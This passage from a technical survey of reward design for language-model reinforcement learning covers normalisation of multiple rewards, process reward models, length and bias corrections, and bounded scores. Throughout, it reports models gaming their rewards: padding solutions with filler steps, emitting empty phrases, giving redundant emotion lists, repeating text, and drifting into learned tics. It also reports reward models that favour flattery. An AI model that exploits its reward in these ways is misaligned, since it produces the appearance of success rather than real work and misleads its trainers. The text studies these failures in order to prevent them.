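where σᵢ is the standard deviation of reward i and σ is that of the total. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total has a standard deviation of √26, or 5.1. The correlations are then 0.20 and 0.98, so the advantage hardly reflects the first reward at all.

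A reward can vary a lot without being important or even informative. In a test with 50 possible actions, Ichihara and colleagues used three rewards that measured the same underlying value with different amounts of noise. GRPO learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, because the noisiest one dominated the total.

Both MO-GRPO and GDPO deal with this by normalising each reward separately before adding the results:

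A = Σ wᵢ · (Rᵢ − mean(Rᵢ)) / std(Rᵢ)

MO-GRPO sets every weight wᵢ to 1. If two rewards are uncorrelated, each then has a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage, whatever its original scale. GDPO allows different weights and rescales the advantages across the whole training batch so that adding rewards does not make the updates larger.

| Task and model | Measure | Sum normalised | Each reward normalised |
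|---|---|---|---|
| tool calls, Qwen2.5-1.5B | accuracy | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | correct format | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | accuracy | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | over the length limit | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| Japanese translation, Llama-3.2-3B | accuracy score | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| | readability score | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Chinese translation, Llama-3.2-3B | not in Chinese | 68.7% | 5.6% |

The gains were not uniform, and DeepSeek-R1-7B did slightly worse with separate normalisation on two of the five maths tests. When Liu and colleagues trained the same model to write code with rewards for passing tests, being brief and running without errors, both methods passed about the same share of tests, but separate normalisation produced fewer programs that crashed or failed to compile. Separate normalisation also worked better with the conditional length reward, reaching 57.7% on AIME with 12.3% of responses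 over the length limit.

Liu and colleagues attribute the gains to a finer training signal. With two responses and two pass/fail rewards, ordinary GRPO gives the same advantages whether their total rewards are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2. Normalising each reward separately makes the advantages twice as large in the second case. *BalCapRL* (2026), a study of image captioning, extends the argument to graded rewards. If a response's individual rewards change but their total does not, its advantage stays the same under ordinary GRPO but generally changes under separate normalisation.

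This is not always a defect, because a designer who chose the weights carefully may want responses with equal totals to count equally. Separate normalisation also fails to distinguish some combinations. Suppose three responses earn 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other. With equal weights, the normalised scores for the two rewards are exact opposites and cancel, although Liu and colleagues say that the advantages are non-zero in this case.

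The translation results suggest that the scale of the rewards was the main problem. Ichihara and colleagues also prevented the exploit by dividing each reward by a fixed standard deviation estimated from earlier data. After they added the wrong-language penalty, ordinary GRPO did almost as well as separate normalisation. GPT-4o-mini rated its translations above the untrained model's 71.5% of the time, compared with 74.0% for separate normalisation.

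Balancing two conflicting rewards can also keep a model from learning much. In a test of general instruction following, one reward came from a reward model that favoured long answers, and the other favoured answers close to a reference length. After training with each reward normalised separately, Llama's scores had barely changed, at 5.28 on the reward model, up from 5.26, and 0.42 on length. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome for conflicting goals.

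Separate normalisation also does not ensure that correctness takes priority. In the example with four proofs, it gives the correct proof an advantage of −1.71, slightly worse than before, because length and repetition each have as much weight as correctness and both lower this proof's score.

The same problem arises with safety. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), on training caregiver agents, points out that safety becomes one of five equally normalised rewards. High scores on the other four can outweigh a safety violation, even though normalisation amplifies rare violations. If one response in a group of ten breaks a safety rule, its safety advantage is −3, compared with −1 if half do.

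*Plan-R1* (2025), a paper on trajectory planning, warns that dividing by the standard deviation can distort the priorities designers set through the size of the rewards. If only one route in a group loses points, it gets the same negative advantage whether it loses 10 for a collision or 0.1 for a jerky turn.

### A length penalty that repaired an exploit

A length term can also remove an incentive to exploit the reward. *AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to name the emotions of people in videos. The reward compared the model's list of emotion words with the correct labels. Synonyms did not lower the score, and each extra word added another chance of a match, so the model learned to give long, redundant lists.

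The researchers multiplied the accuracy reward by a penalty whenever the number of predicted words n exceeded the number of labels m. They tried three versions:

| Penalty factor | Value for 3 labels and 9 predicted words | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 68.39 |
| log m / log n | 0.50 | 68.05 |
| m / n | 0.33 | 67.79 |
| 1 / (n − m + 1) | 0.14 | 67.60 |

All three penalties stopped the overlong lists. Test scores fell slightly, but the model may not have become worse at recognising emotions, because the test uses the same kind of score that had rewarded long lists. Lian and colleagues advise against the strictest penalty, 1 / (n − m + 1), because the reward deteriorated during training. When there is only one correct label, the logarithmic penalty is the harshest of the three, though it looks the mildest. One extra word then cancels the entire reward, because log 1 is 0.

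The penalty multiplies the accuracy reward, so a short list of wrong emotions still receives no reward. Adding further rewards was less successful. Accuracy and format rewards together worked better than accuracy alone, but combining five rewards, including one for consistency between the reasoning and the answer, lowered performance.

### The "Nerdy" personality reward

A style reward can also change responses it was not meant to affect. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) describes how the company's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors.

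OpenAI first noticed the pattern in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was too familiar in conversation, so staff checked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include both in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

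The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found that the creatures were concentrated in responses using the "Nerdy" personality. Users could choose this setting, which instructed the model to be playful and to use humour against pretension. It accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Nerdy responses therefore averaged nearly 80 times as many mentions as other responses.

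OpenAI then used Codex, its coding tool, to compare responses from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same tasks that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, it tended to score the responses with creature words higher.

This is good evidence that training favoured such responses, but it does not show that the words themselves caused the extra reward. A response that mentions a goblin may also be more playful in other ways. Changing only the word and scoring the response again would separate the two explanations, but OpenAI reports no such test. OpenAI also does not give the reward formula or the average difference in scores.

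The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but the habit also appeared without them. OpenAI tracked mentions in both conditions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion, though from a much lower level without the instructions.

OpenAI infers from this that the habit spread from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour. It suggests a feedback loop in which the reward made creature words more common in the model's responses, and OpenAI then used some of those responses in supervised fine-tuning. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

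The parallel rise fits this explanation, but something else in training could have raised both rates. The examples in the fine-tuning data show that the loop was possible, but not how much of the increase it caused. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, which is a stronger sign that the behavior no longer depended on the setting. To measure the reward's effect directly, OpenAI would have had to train otherwise identical models with and without it, and it describes no such experiment.

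OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, which reduced creature mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking without retraining. It also removed the reward from training and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. Its April account gives no results from a model trained entirely after these training changes, so it does not show how well they worked.

GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Employees testing it in Codex immediately noticed the goblin references, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction is never to mention goblins, pigeons or any other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's request.

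## Rewards for intermediate reasoning steps

A process reward model scores every step of a solution, so two wrong answers can earn different rewards. When training adds up these scores, a language model can earn more by writing extra steps than by reaching the right answer. Several methods remove this incentive. With one of them, models needed about 30% of the training steps that a final-answer reward required, but those trained on step scores alone still ended up exploiting the scores.

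### Training the scorer

A process reward model learns from solutions in which each step is labelled. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of label. A correctness label records whether the step itself is right. A value label estimates how likely the solution is to end in the right answer if it continues from that step. The two can differ, since a correct step may not help to reach the answer.

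The usual model outputs a score r between 0 and 1 for each step. If the label y is 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one, training minimises

−[y · log r + (1 − y) · log(1 − r)]

For a good step, this error is 0.11 at a score of 0.9 and 2.30 at a score of 0.1.

Human labels are expensive, so many researchers generate labels automatically. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, had a language model finish each partial solution eight times and labelled the latest step good if any of the eight answers was right. This test is lenient, because a model with a 20% chance of succeeding from some point will succeed at least once in eight attempts 83% of the time. A sentence that only restates the question also gets a good label if the model can still solve the problem afterwards.

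In reinforcement learning, the simplest approach adds the step scores to the main reward R for a correct final answer. For a response with K steps, the total is

R + λ(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_K)

### Why a sum of step scores pays for length

Suppose λ is 1, a right answer is worth 1 and every plausible step scores 0.1.

| Response | Step scores | Final answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| five steps, right answer | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
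| twenty steps, wrong answer | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |

A wrong answer earns more total reward than a correct one whenever it has more than ten extra steps. Lowering λ to 0.1 raises this threshold to 100 extra steps but does not remove it, and higher step scores lower the threshold. In training, Gao and colleagues gave the final answer five times the weight of a step score, but six extra steps scoring 0.95 each would still outweigh a correct final answer.

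When trained on maths problems with PPO, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct learned to pad its solutions. In one example, it opened with five plausible steps that scored between 0.93 and 0.98. Later steps were just a single word, such as "ready" or "nothing", or an emoji. These scored only 0.12 to 0.20 each, but the total reward for the response was 146. The five opening steps and a right answer would have earned less than 10.

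Simple corrections for length did not reliably solve the problem. When the researchers padded correct solutions, the padded version could still score higher under both a fixed penalty per step and normalisation by length.

### Clipping and differencing

Gao and colleagues proposed two ways to limit the total. *Clipping* subtracts a threshold η from each score and replaces any positive result with zero:

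F_k = min(r_k − η, 0)

With η = 0.9, a step that scores 0.95 receives a reward of 0 and a step that scores 0.15 receives −0.75, so an extra step can never raise the total. An empty response also receives 0, so the final-answer reward has to provide the incentive to solve the problem.

*Differencing* rewards each step with its score minus the next step's score, except that the second-to-last step keeps its full score and the last step earns nothing. If four steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7, their rewards are 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0. These rewards add up to 0.9, the first step's score, and the rewards from the second step onwards add up to 0.8, the second step's score. Padding added later in the solution doesn't change either sum.

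The table shows the resulting accuracy on MATH when the model always chose its most likely next token.

| Training reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| none (untrained model) | 24.9% |
| final answer only | 30.6% |
| final answer and raw step scores | 11.2% |
| final answer and clipped scores | 30.3% |
| final answer and differenced scores | 30.7% |
| final answer and scores with both changes | 31.4% |

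The figure for raw scores comes from the first of five passes through the data, because performance got worse later. Clipping and differencing prevented this collapse, but even together they scored less than one point higher than training on the final answer alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Process reward models therefore seemed risky and of little benefit in these 2024 experiments.

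### Subtracting the average score

Differencing limits the reward for steps, but the total still depends on the first step's score. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, remove this dependence by subtracting the response's average step score:

F′_k = F_k − mean(F₁, …, F_K)

The adjusted rewards always add up to zero, because the sum of the scores equals K times their mean:

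F′₁ + … + F′_K = (F₁ + … + F_K) − K · mean(F₁, …, F_K) = 0

The padded wrong answer above now gets a total reward of 0, and the short right answer gets 1. Like potential-based shaping, this does not change the objective, so if every answer in a group is wrong, they all still get the same total reward.

The step scores can now only move credit between the steps of one response. Scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6 become 0.25, 0.15, −0.35 and −0.05. Whether this helps depends on the training algorithm. GRPO in its simplest form compares whole responses, so the redistribution would have no effect. PPO credits a step with all the rewards from that point on, which gives the four steps 0, −0.25, −0.40 and −0.05. The good second step then gets less credit than the mediocre last one, unless PPO's value estimates correct for it.

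A second method adapts ADOPS, which corrects only harmful bonuses. The adapted method lowers the step rewards of a wrong response until their total is just below that of the best correct response, and raises the rewards of correct responses that would otherwise score too low. The language-model version doesn't need a separate network to estimate values, because the final result is known once the response is complete.

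Forbes and colleagues tested both methods on VersaPRM, a set of about 84,000 stored responses to 5,750 questions from many subjects. Each step has a label of 1 or −1. For each question, they checked whether the responses with the highest total reward had the right answer.

| Step rewards | Right answer, highest total | Right answer, lower total | Wrong answer, highest total | Wrong answer, lower total |
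|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 7.4% | 44.8% | 3.2% | 44.6% |
| differenced | 51.6% | 0.6% | 13.5% | 34.2% |
| average subtracted | 52.2% | 0% | 0% | 47.8% |
| adapted ADOPS | 52.2% | 0% | 0% | 47.8% |

The original rewards thus misclassified 44.8% of all responses as suboptimal although their answers were right. Many of these may have scored lower only than another right answer with more good steps, which is a fairly harmless mistake. Wrong answers with the highest total reward are more worrying, and they made up only 3.2% of the data but about 30% of the top-scoring responses.

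Differencing nearly eliminated the first error but increased the second to 13.5%. With these labels, a right answer totals 2 if its first step is good and 0 if that step is bad, while a wrong answer totals 1 or −1. A wrong answer with a good first step therefore beats a right answer with a bad one. Since only 0.6% of responses were right answers that lost, most of the 13.5% probably came from questions for which the data contained no right answer. In training, differencing would favour some wrong answers to those questions over others, with the same potential benefits and risks as partial credit.

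The other two methods removed both errors, as their proofs predict. The researchers analyzed stored responses and did not train a language model with the corrected rewards, so the results confirm that the incentives are right on this data but do not show that a model would learn faster.

### Rewarding progress

A correct step doesn't necessarily bring the solution any closer. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) therefore rewards each step by how much it changes a separate prover model's chance of finishing the solution correctly. A step that raises that chance from 30% to 55% earns 0.25, while one that only restates the question earns about 0.

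The prover has to differ from the model being trained. If they are the same, the step rewards produce the same expected update as the final-answer reward alone. A very strong prover is no better, because it can succeed from almost any point and so gives nearly every step a score of 0.

One way to make a suitable prover is to let the model try K times and count a success if any attempt is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. The table shows what happens when a good step raises p from 5% to 10%.

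| Attempts K | Prover's success before | Prover's success after | Reward for the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 10.0% | 0.05 |
| 4 | 18.5% | 34.4% | 0.16 |
| 128 | 99.9% | nearly 100% | 0.001 |

If the success rates are exact, the progress rewards over a whole response add up to the final result, 1 or 0, minus the prover's chance of success at the start. Padding can't increase this sum. But if training also credited each step with all later progress, the step rewards would give the learner no new information, for the same reason that potential-based shaping leaves a flat objective flat. Setlur and colleagues instead credit each step with its own progress plus the model's expected final reward. A useful step can then gain credit even in a response that ends in a wrong answer.

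They tested this on Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, using a trained network to predict the prover's progress. Accuracy on maths problems was over 7% higher than with outcome rewards alone, and the smaller model learned about six times faster. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both models, so the prover need not be stronger than the model being trained.

When the researchers rewarded a strong prover's chance of success after each step, instead of the change in that chance, the model learned only to rephrase the question, because rephrasing keeps the chance high and avoids the risk of a mistake. Progress rewards did not help Prakash and Buvanesh's model, which never succeeded at its task.

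### Judging a solution by its weakest step

A single error can make a chain of reasoning fail, however good the other steps are. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the sum of the step scores with their minimum. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its credit, and later steps get none.

Suppose a solution starts with two planning steps, followed by an error and then a conclusion. The reward model gives wrong steps negative scores.

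| Step | Score | Credit with the sum | Credit with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| first planning step | 0.8 | 1.1 | −0.5 |
| second planning step | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| wrong calculation | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| conclusion | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

Summing the step rewards reinforces the planning and discourages the calculation. In the experiments, models trained on the sum learned to plan without ever solving the problem. Taking the minimum instead gives no separate credit for planning and removes the reward for padding. In the earlier example, both responses have a minimum of 0.1, so the response with the right answer scores 1.1 and the other scores 0.1.

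The researchers compared three kinds of reward on about 8,000 maths problems. The last column shows a mixture in which the model received step scores on every problem but a final-answer reward on only a tenth of them.

| Model | Untrained | Final answers only | Step scores only | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
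| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

These accuracies are averages over five tests, and the runs with step scores used the minimum score. Those runs reached the same accuracy on MATH-500 as final-answer training in about 30% as many training steps. When the step scores were summed instead, training collapsed at training step 25, even with final-answer rewards included.

The gain in speed is better established than the gain in final accuracy. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the mixture scored 5 points higher than final-answer training, but one small test, AMC23, accounts for 4.5 of those points. The figures also come from the best version of each model saved during training, so they would not show any later decline.

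Every run trained on step scores alone eventually went wrong. In one, the final-answer reward dropped sharply from step 270 while the step reward kept rising. The model had begun to write irrelevant phrases such as "Thank you", or nothing. Such a response contains no wrong step, so its lowest step score is high. The reward model processes text from left to right, so its score for a phrase can't reflect the fact that no solution follows. Training on both rewards remained stable in the main experiments, because an empty response never earns the final-answer reward.

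The baseline for the step scores can also create an exploit. In one version, Cheng and colleagues subtracted the average step score of the other responses from each step's score. This penalised responses with many steps, so the model learned to put its whole response into one very long step.

### Penalties for repetition

Repetition can return even when extra steps earn nothing. Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores in the mixture and trained Qwen2.5-7B again. Until step 361, only wrong responses were highly repetitive, and they did no visible harm. Then some long, highly repetitive responses passed the final-answer check. Training reinforced them, and accuracy collapsed within five updates.

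The researchers tried to prevent this with a filter that measured how much of a response repeated earlier text. A correct response above the limit earned 0 instead of 1. The filter did not help much, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways it missed.

Any penalty that depends on detecting repetition has this weakness. Suppose a plausible step receives a reward of 0.1 and each detected repeat receives a penalty of 0.3. If the detector catches a repeat with probability q, repeating a step earns 0.1 − 0.3q on average, which is positive when q is below one third. A larger penalty lowers this threshold but also punishes legitimate repetition, such as checking a calculation twice, more severely. Clipping step scores, averaging them or taking their minimum avoids the need to detect repetition, but a final-answer check can still reward a repetitive response.

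Yan and colleagues (2026) also penalised repeated phrases when training on Lean proofs, but only together with a length score, so their results do not isolate the penalty's effect.

### Learning speed against the risk of exploits

Very accurate step rewards can raise a model's success rate far more than a final-answer reward does. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single competition problem, which was to count the pairs of whole numbers that satisfy an equation. A language model judge gave credit for five intermediate results, with much more credit for later ones. The model solved the problem in 3.9% of attempts before training, 10.2% after training with the final-answer reward, and 92.2% after training with the step rewards instead.

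This is close to a best case, because the researchers designed the judge for the same problem they tested the model on. Even so, in another run, Clay and colleagues first trained the model to avoid the correct solution. Step rewards then raised its average reward to about 0.6, but it never solved the problem, as with partial credit on Manufactoria's PREPEND puzzles.

General-purpose reward models are much easier to exploit. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on step scores alone. Its rewards rose to between 0.8 and 1.0, but its accuracy stayed between 0% and 4%. With the reward model that used the minimum step score, the small model wrote empty statements instead of solutions.

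Liu and colleagues also reach a mixed conclusion in their survey. Process reward models often work better than outcome reward models for choosing among finished solutions, but their advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning. A model in training can learn to produce new solutions that exploit the scorer's mistakes, which can't happen when the solutions are fixed in advance.

The savings in training steps also leave out the work of labelling data and the computation needed to run the reward model on every response. Step scores are therefore most attractive when final answers take a lot of work to check, or when successes are rare but possible. Cheng and colleagues' mixture needed known answers for only a tenth of its problems. The final-answer reward is worth recording even when it isn't used in training, because a fall in that reward while step scores rise is an early sign that the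 model has started to exploit the scorer.

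## Added terms inside learned reward models

Reward models learn from people's choices between responses, so they also learn to reward anything that tends to accompany the preferred responses, such as length. Designers can separate out such a property, remove it from the finished score or limit how high the score can go. These measures prevent particular exploits, but they don't make the score safe to maximise. In one experiment, the model's win rate peaked at about 70% both with and without a limit on the score, but it ended at 71% with the limit and 0.1% without it.

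### Fitting scores to preferences

The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the preferred one. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, describe the usual design. Developers take a fine-tuned language model and add a layer that turns its internal representation of the response into one number, the score r. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, then gives the probability that people prefer response A to response B:

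P = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training minimises the loss −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected), where the σ term is the model's predicted probability that the preferred response is the better one. If the preferred response scores 1 point higher, that probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. The loss is 0.05 if it scores 3 points higher and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower.

The loss depends only on the score differences within the pairs in the data, so it doesn't determine how far apart the scores of a particular policy's likely outputs will be. In Razin and colleagues' theorem, that spread limits learning speed.

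Minimizing the loss also leads the reward model to use any feature that predicts the choice. If people choose the longer of two otherwise equal responses 70% of the time, the best fit scores the longer one higher by log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. The reward model then contains an unintended auxiliary term for length.

Designers can modify a learned reward by giving the reward model a second output, adding a second task to its training, correcting the score it outputs, penalising the policy for drifting from its starting point, or replacing the single score with a list of written criteria.

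### A penalty for leaving the starting model

The drift penalty is the most common of these. If π₀ is the starting model, the policy trains on

r(y) − β · log(π(y) / π₀(y))

where β is the penalty's weight. Averaged over the policy's responses, the logarithm is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of how far the policy has moved. With β = 0.1, a response that has become ten times as likely costs 0.23.

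At the start of training, π equals π₀, so the penalty is zero for every response. The penalty can't help on a plateau, because if all scores are equal, the best policy under this reward is the starting model.

The penalty's protection against exploits depends heavily on β. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β). Suppose ordinary responses score 0 and one exploit scores 2, but the starting model produces the exploit only once in a million responses. The best policy then produces it 99.8% of the time at β = 0.1, 2.2% of the time at β = 0.2, and almost never at β = 0.5. However, raising β equally suppresses an excellent response that is just as rare and also scores 2.

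Experiments show this trade-off. Chen and colleagues found that a larger β kept responses from growing too long but lowered the win score, because the policy stayed close to where it began. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) raised the weight from 0.01 to 0.1 in a setting with severe reward hacking, and the win rate went up.

### Separating length from quality

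ODIN, the method that Chen and colleagues proposed, gives the reward model two outputs, or *heads*. One produces a quality score r_Q and the other a length score r_L, and training fits their sum to the preferences. An additional loss sorts the contents of the two heads:

|corr(r_Q, length)| − corr(r_L, length)

Its minimum is −1, reached when r_L correlates perfectly with length and r_Q is uncorrelated with it. The designers then discard r_L and train the policy on r_Q alone. In the example above, the 0.85 for longer responses would ideally end up in r_L and be discarded with it.

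Chen and colleagues compared methods by their win score at each response length, since a judge may also favour long responses. ODIN did better than ordinary reward models at the same length, even when those used clipped scores, a length penalty and a more compute-intensive search for good settings. Subtracting a fixed amount per token helped less. The relation between reward and length changes as the policy changes, so one fixed penalty can't match it throughout training.

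ODIN's correlation has a similar weakness because it covers the responses in the reward model's training data, not those the policy later writes. It also measures only linear relationships. If responses of 100, 200 and 300 tokens have quality scores of 0, 1 and 0, the correlation is zero, but the policy still earns more for writing 200 tokens.

In later tests, Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with ODIN for one pass through the data. The trained model's win rate against the starting model fell to zero, and its responses were four times as long even though ODIN takes length out of the quality score. ODIN may also give the policy less reward signal to learn from on a plateau, since responses that differ mainly in length now score about the same.

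### Training on attribute scores as well

In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) added information instead of removing it. Their reward model also has two heads on a shared network. The first learns from preference pairs, and the second predicts people's ratings of attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Training minimises the sum of the Bradley–Terry loss and the squared error of the predicted ratings.

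The policy can train on the first head alone, so that it has no separate attribute reward to optimize. The ratings then affect the reward only through the shared network, much as UNREAL's prediction tasks affected its policy through a shared representation of the screen.

The researchers tested this on prompts from a different source than the reward model's training data, with a larger reward model standing in for the true objective. They applied optimization pressure through PPO training and *best-of-n* selection, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. They raised n to 405. As n grows, errors in the scores become more likely to determine which response is kept.

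ODIN improved the true objective slightly under best-of-n selection but lowered it under PPO. Averaging a preference model with a separately trained attribute model worked well under PPO, but did worse than the preference model alone under best-of-n selection because the attribute model was weak. Training the two jointly, as heads of one model, gave the best results under both methods. The preference head alone worked about as well as the average of both heads, which suggests that joint training helped by improving the model's internal features.

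Zhang and colleagues also present a theorem that a response's average attribute score is at least c times its preference score, minus a constant ε. The theorem is weak support because the features are bounded and both scores are linear in them, so some ε always satisfies the inequality, and a large ε makes it uninformative. The experiments are better evidence, though they used a policy of only 2 billion parameters.

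Joint training could make the scores of likely outputs more distinct if the ratings differ between responses that the preference data do not distinguish. But neither loss guarantees this, so a designer would have to sample responses from the policy and measure the variance of their rewards.

### Bounding the score

A simpler approach leaves the reward model alone and transforms its score. Fu and colleagues observed that several of their training runs started to go wrong once the score passed about 6. Their method, Preference As Reward (PAR), compares each response with a reference response from the starting model:

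reward = σ(r − r_ref)

By the Bradley–Terry formula, this is the predicted probability that people prefer the new response to the reference. It can never exceed 1.

The table shows length-adjusted win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0. The "best" version had the highest win rate on a different test, so it can score below the final version here.

| Method | After one pass | Best version |
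|---|---|---|
| unmodified score | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| ODIN | 0.0% | 69.0% |
| clipping around the running average | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| combining the weights of several reward models | 60.7% | 70.0% |
| rescaling between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

PAR prevented the collapse without improving the best result. In practice, this gives developers more time to stop training before the model deteriorates. PAR also kept working through a second pass, unlike the two runners-up. Clipping probably failed because its ceiling was one standard deviation above the running average, which rises as the policy exploits the score.

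The paper's two theorems explain less than its experiments do. The first limits the variance of returns to 1/(1 − γ)², which is infinite at the usual γ of 1. The second shows that σ(r − r_ref) has the least noise among rewards with the same average, so it compares the curve only with noisier versions of itself and doesn't show that other curves are worse.

To see what the bound does, suppose a well-trained policy's responses score about 5 points above the reference. One group contains a weak, a fair and a good response, plus an exploit that scores 12.

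| Response | r − r_ref | Bounded reward | GRPO advantage, unbounded | GRPO advantage, bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| weak | 4 | 0.9820 | −0.88 | −1.62 |
| fair | 5 | 0.9933 | −0.56 | 0.01 |
| good | 6 | 0.9975 | −0.24 | 0.63 |
| exploit | 12 | 1.0000 | 1.69 | 0.98 |

Without the bound, the exploit raises the average so much that training discourages even the good response. Bounding the scores with σ lets training reinforce the good response too, but the exploit still ranks first because σ preserves the order of the scores.

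Bounding the scores is far more effective with a drift penalty. With β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of the exploit over the good response by e^60 (about 10²⁶) if scores are unbounded, but by only 1.025 if they are bounded.

The drawback is a flatter reward near the ceiling. Four responses with raw scores of −1, 0, 1 and 2 have bounded rewards with a variance of 0.054. With raw scores of 4, 5, 6 and 7, the gaps are the same, but the variance is 0.000045, about 1,200 times smaller. This makes Razin and colleagues' limit on the gradient about 11 times lower. A policy that could still make real improvements would therefore learn them slowly.

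GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels much of this flattening but also magnifies the exploit's tiny lead in reward. In Fu and colleagues' GRPO runs, the unmodified score caused no reward hacking, and PAR was only slightly better late in training.

The curve is just as flat far below the reference. This may be why scores worked better when the researchers centred them on the starting model's responses, which places the policy at the steepest point when training begins. Tighter limits can hinder learning even there, as Chen and colleagues found when they clipped scores to between −1 and 1.

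### Removing a known bias afterwards

If designers know which property distorts the score, they can remove it from the reward model's internal representation. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, represent each response by the list of numbers h that the network passes to its final layer. They average h over verbose correct answers, subtract the average over concise correct answers, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that stands for verbosity. They then remove each response's component along it:

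h′ = h − (p · h) p

When the final layer is linear, with weights w, the score becomes

r′ = r − (w · p)(p · h)

The corrected reward has the form R + λF, where F is the response's verbosity, p · h. The weight λ cancels the reward model's verbosity bias, so it is negative if the model rewards verbosity and positive if the model penalises it.

That flexibility matters because newer reward models often have the opposite bias from older ones. The table shows how often three models scored a correct answer to a school maths problem above an incorrect one.

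| Reward model | Concise correct answer, before → after | Verbose correct answer, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |

DeBERTa looked accurate on verbose answers only because it rewarded length. The two newer models penalised length so strongly that they often scored a wrong answer above a long correct one.

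The correction also helped when the reward models chose among 64 responses per problem. The average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

The same method reduced a bias against expressions of doubt. Before the correction, opening a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" lowered five reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 points. Afterwards the average drop was close to zero. But the share of cases in which the four newer models scored a direct correct answer above a hedged one also fell, from 85–100% to 56–77%. A policy trained on the corrected reward would gain less by overstating its confidence, but it would also gain less by answering directly when it is right.

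Flattery was harder to remove. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models gave agreement the higher score in 24% to 63% of cases, even on questions they otherwise scored correctly. Removing a direction for agreement also reduced agreement with users who were right, or caused other losses.

Removing several biases at once lowered average accuracy on the RewardBench2 test from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues count this as no meaningful loss, but they allowed a margin of 5 points, which is as wide as the spread among the top five reward models. For one Skywork model, the average gap between preferred and rejected responses shrank from 3.65 to 2.95. If all gaps shrank in that proportion, the reward variance would fall by about a third and the limit on the gradient by about 13%, which would be acceptable if the lost differences came from the biases.

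### Lists of written criteria

Some designers replace the single score with a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a language model checks one by one. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward as

R = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K

where s_k is the score on criterion k and w_k its weight. Such a list works like partial credit, so it can help a stalled learner or trap it at a mediocre answer.

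A list of criteria also gives the policy an incentive to meet the easy ones. If correctness has a weight of 3 and seven presentation criteria have a weight of 1 each, a wrong answer that meets all seven scores 7, while a correct answer that meets three of them scores 6.

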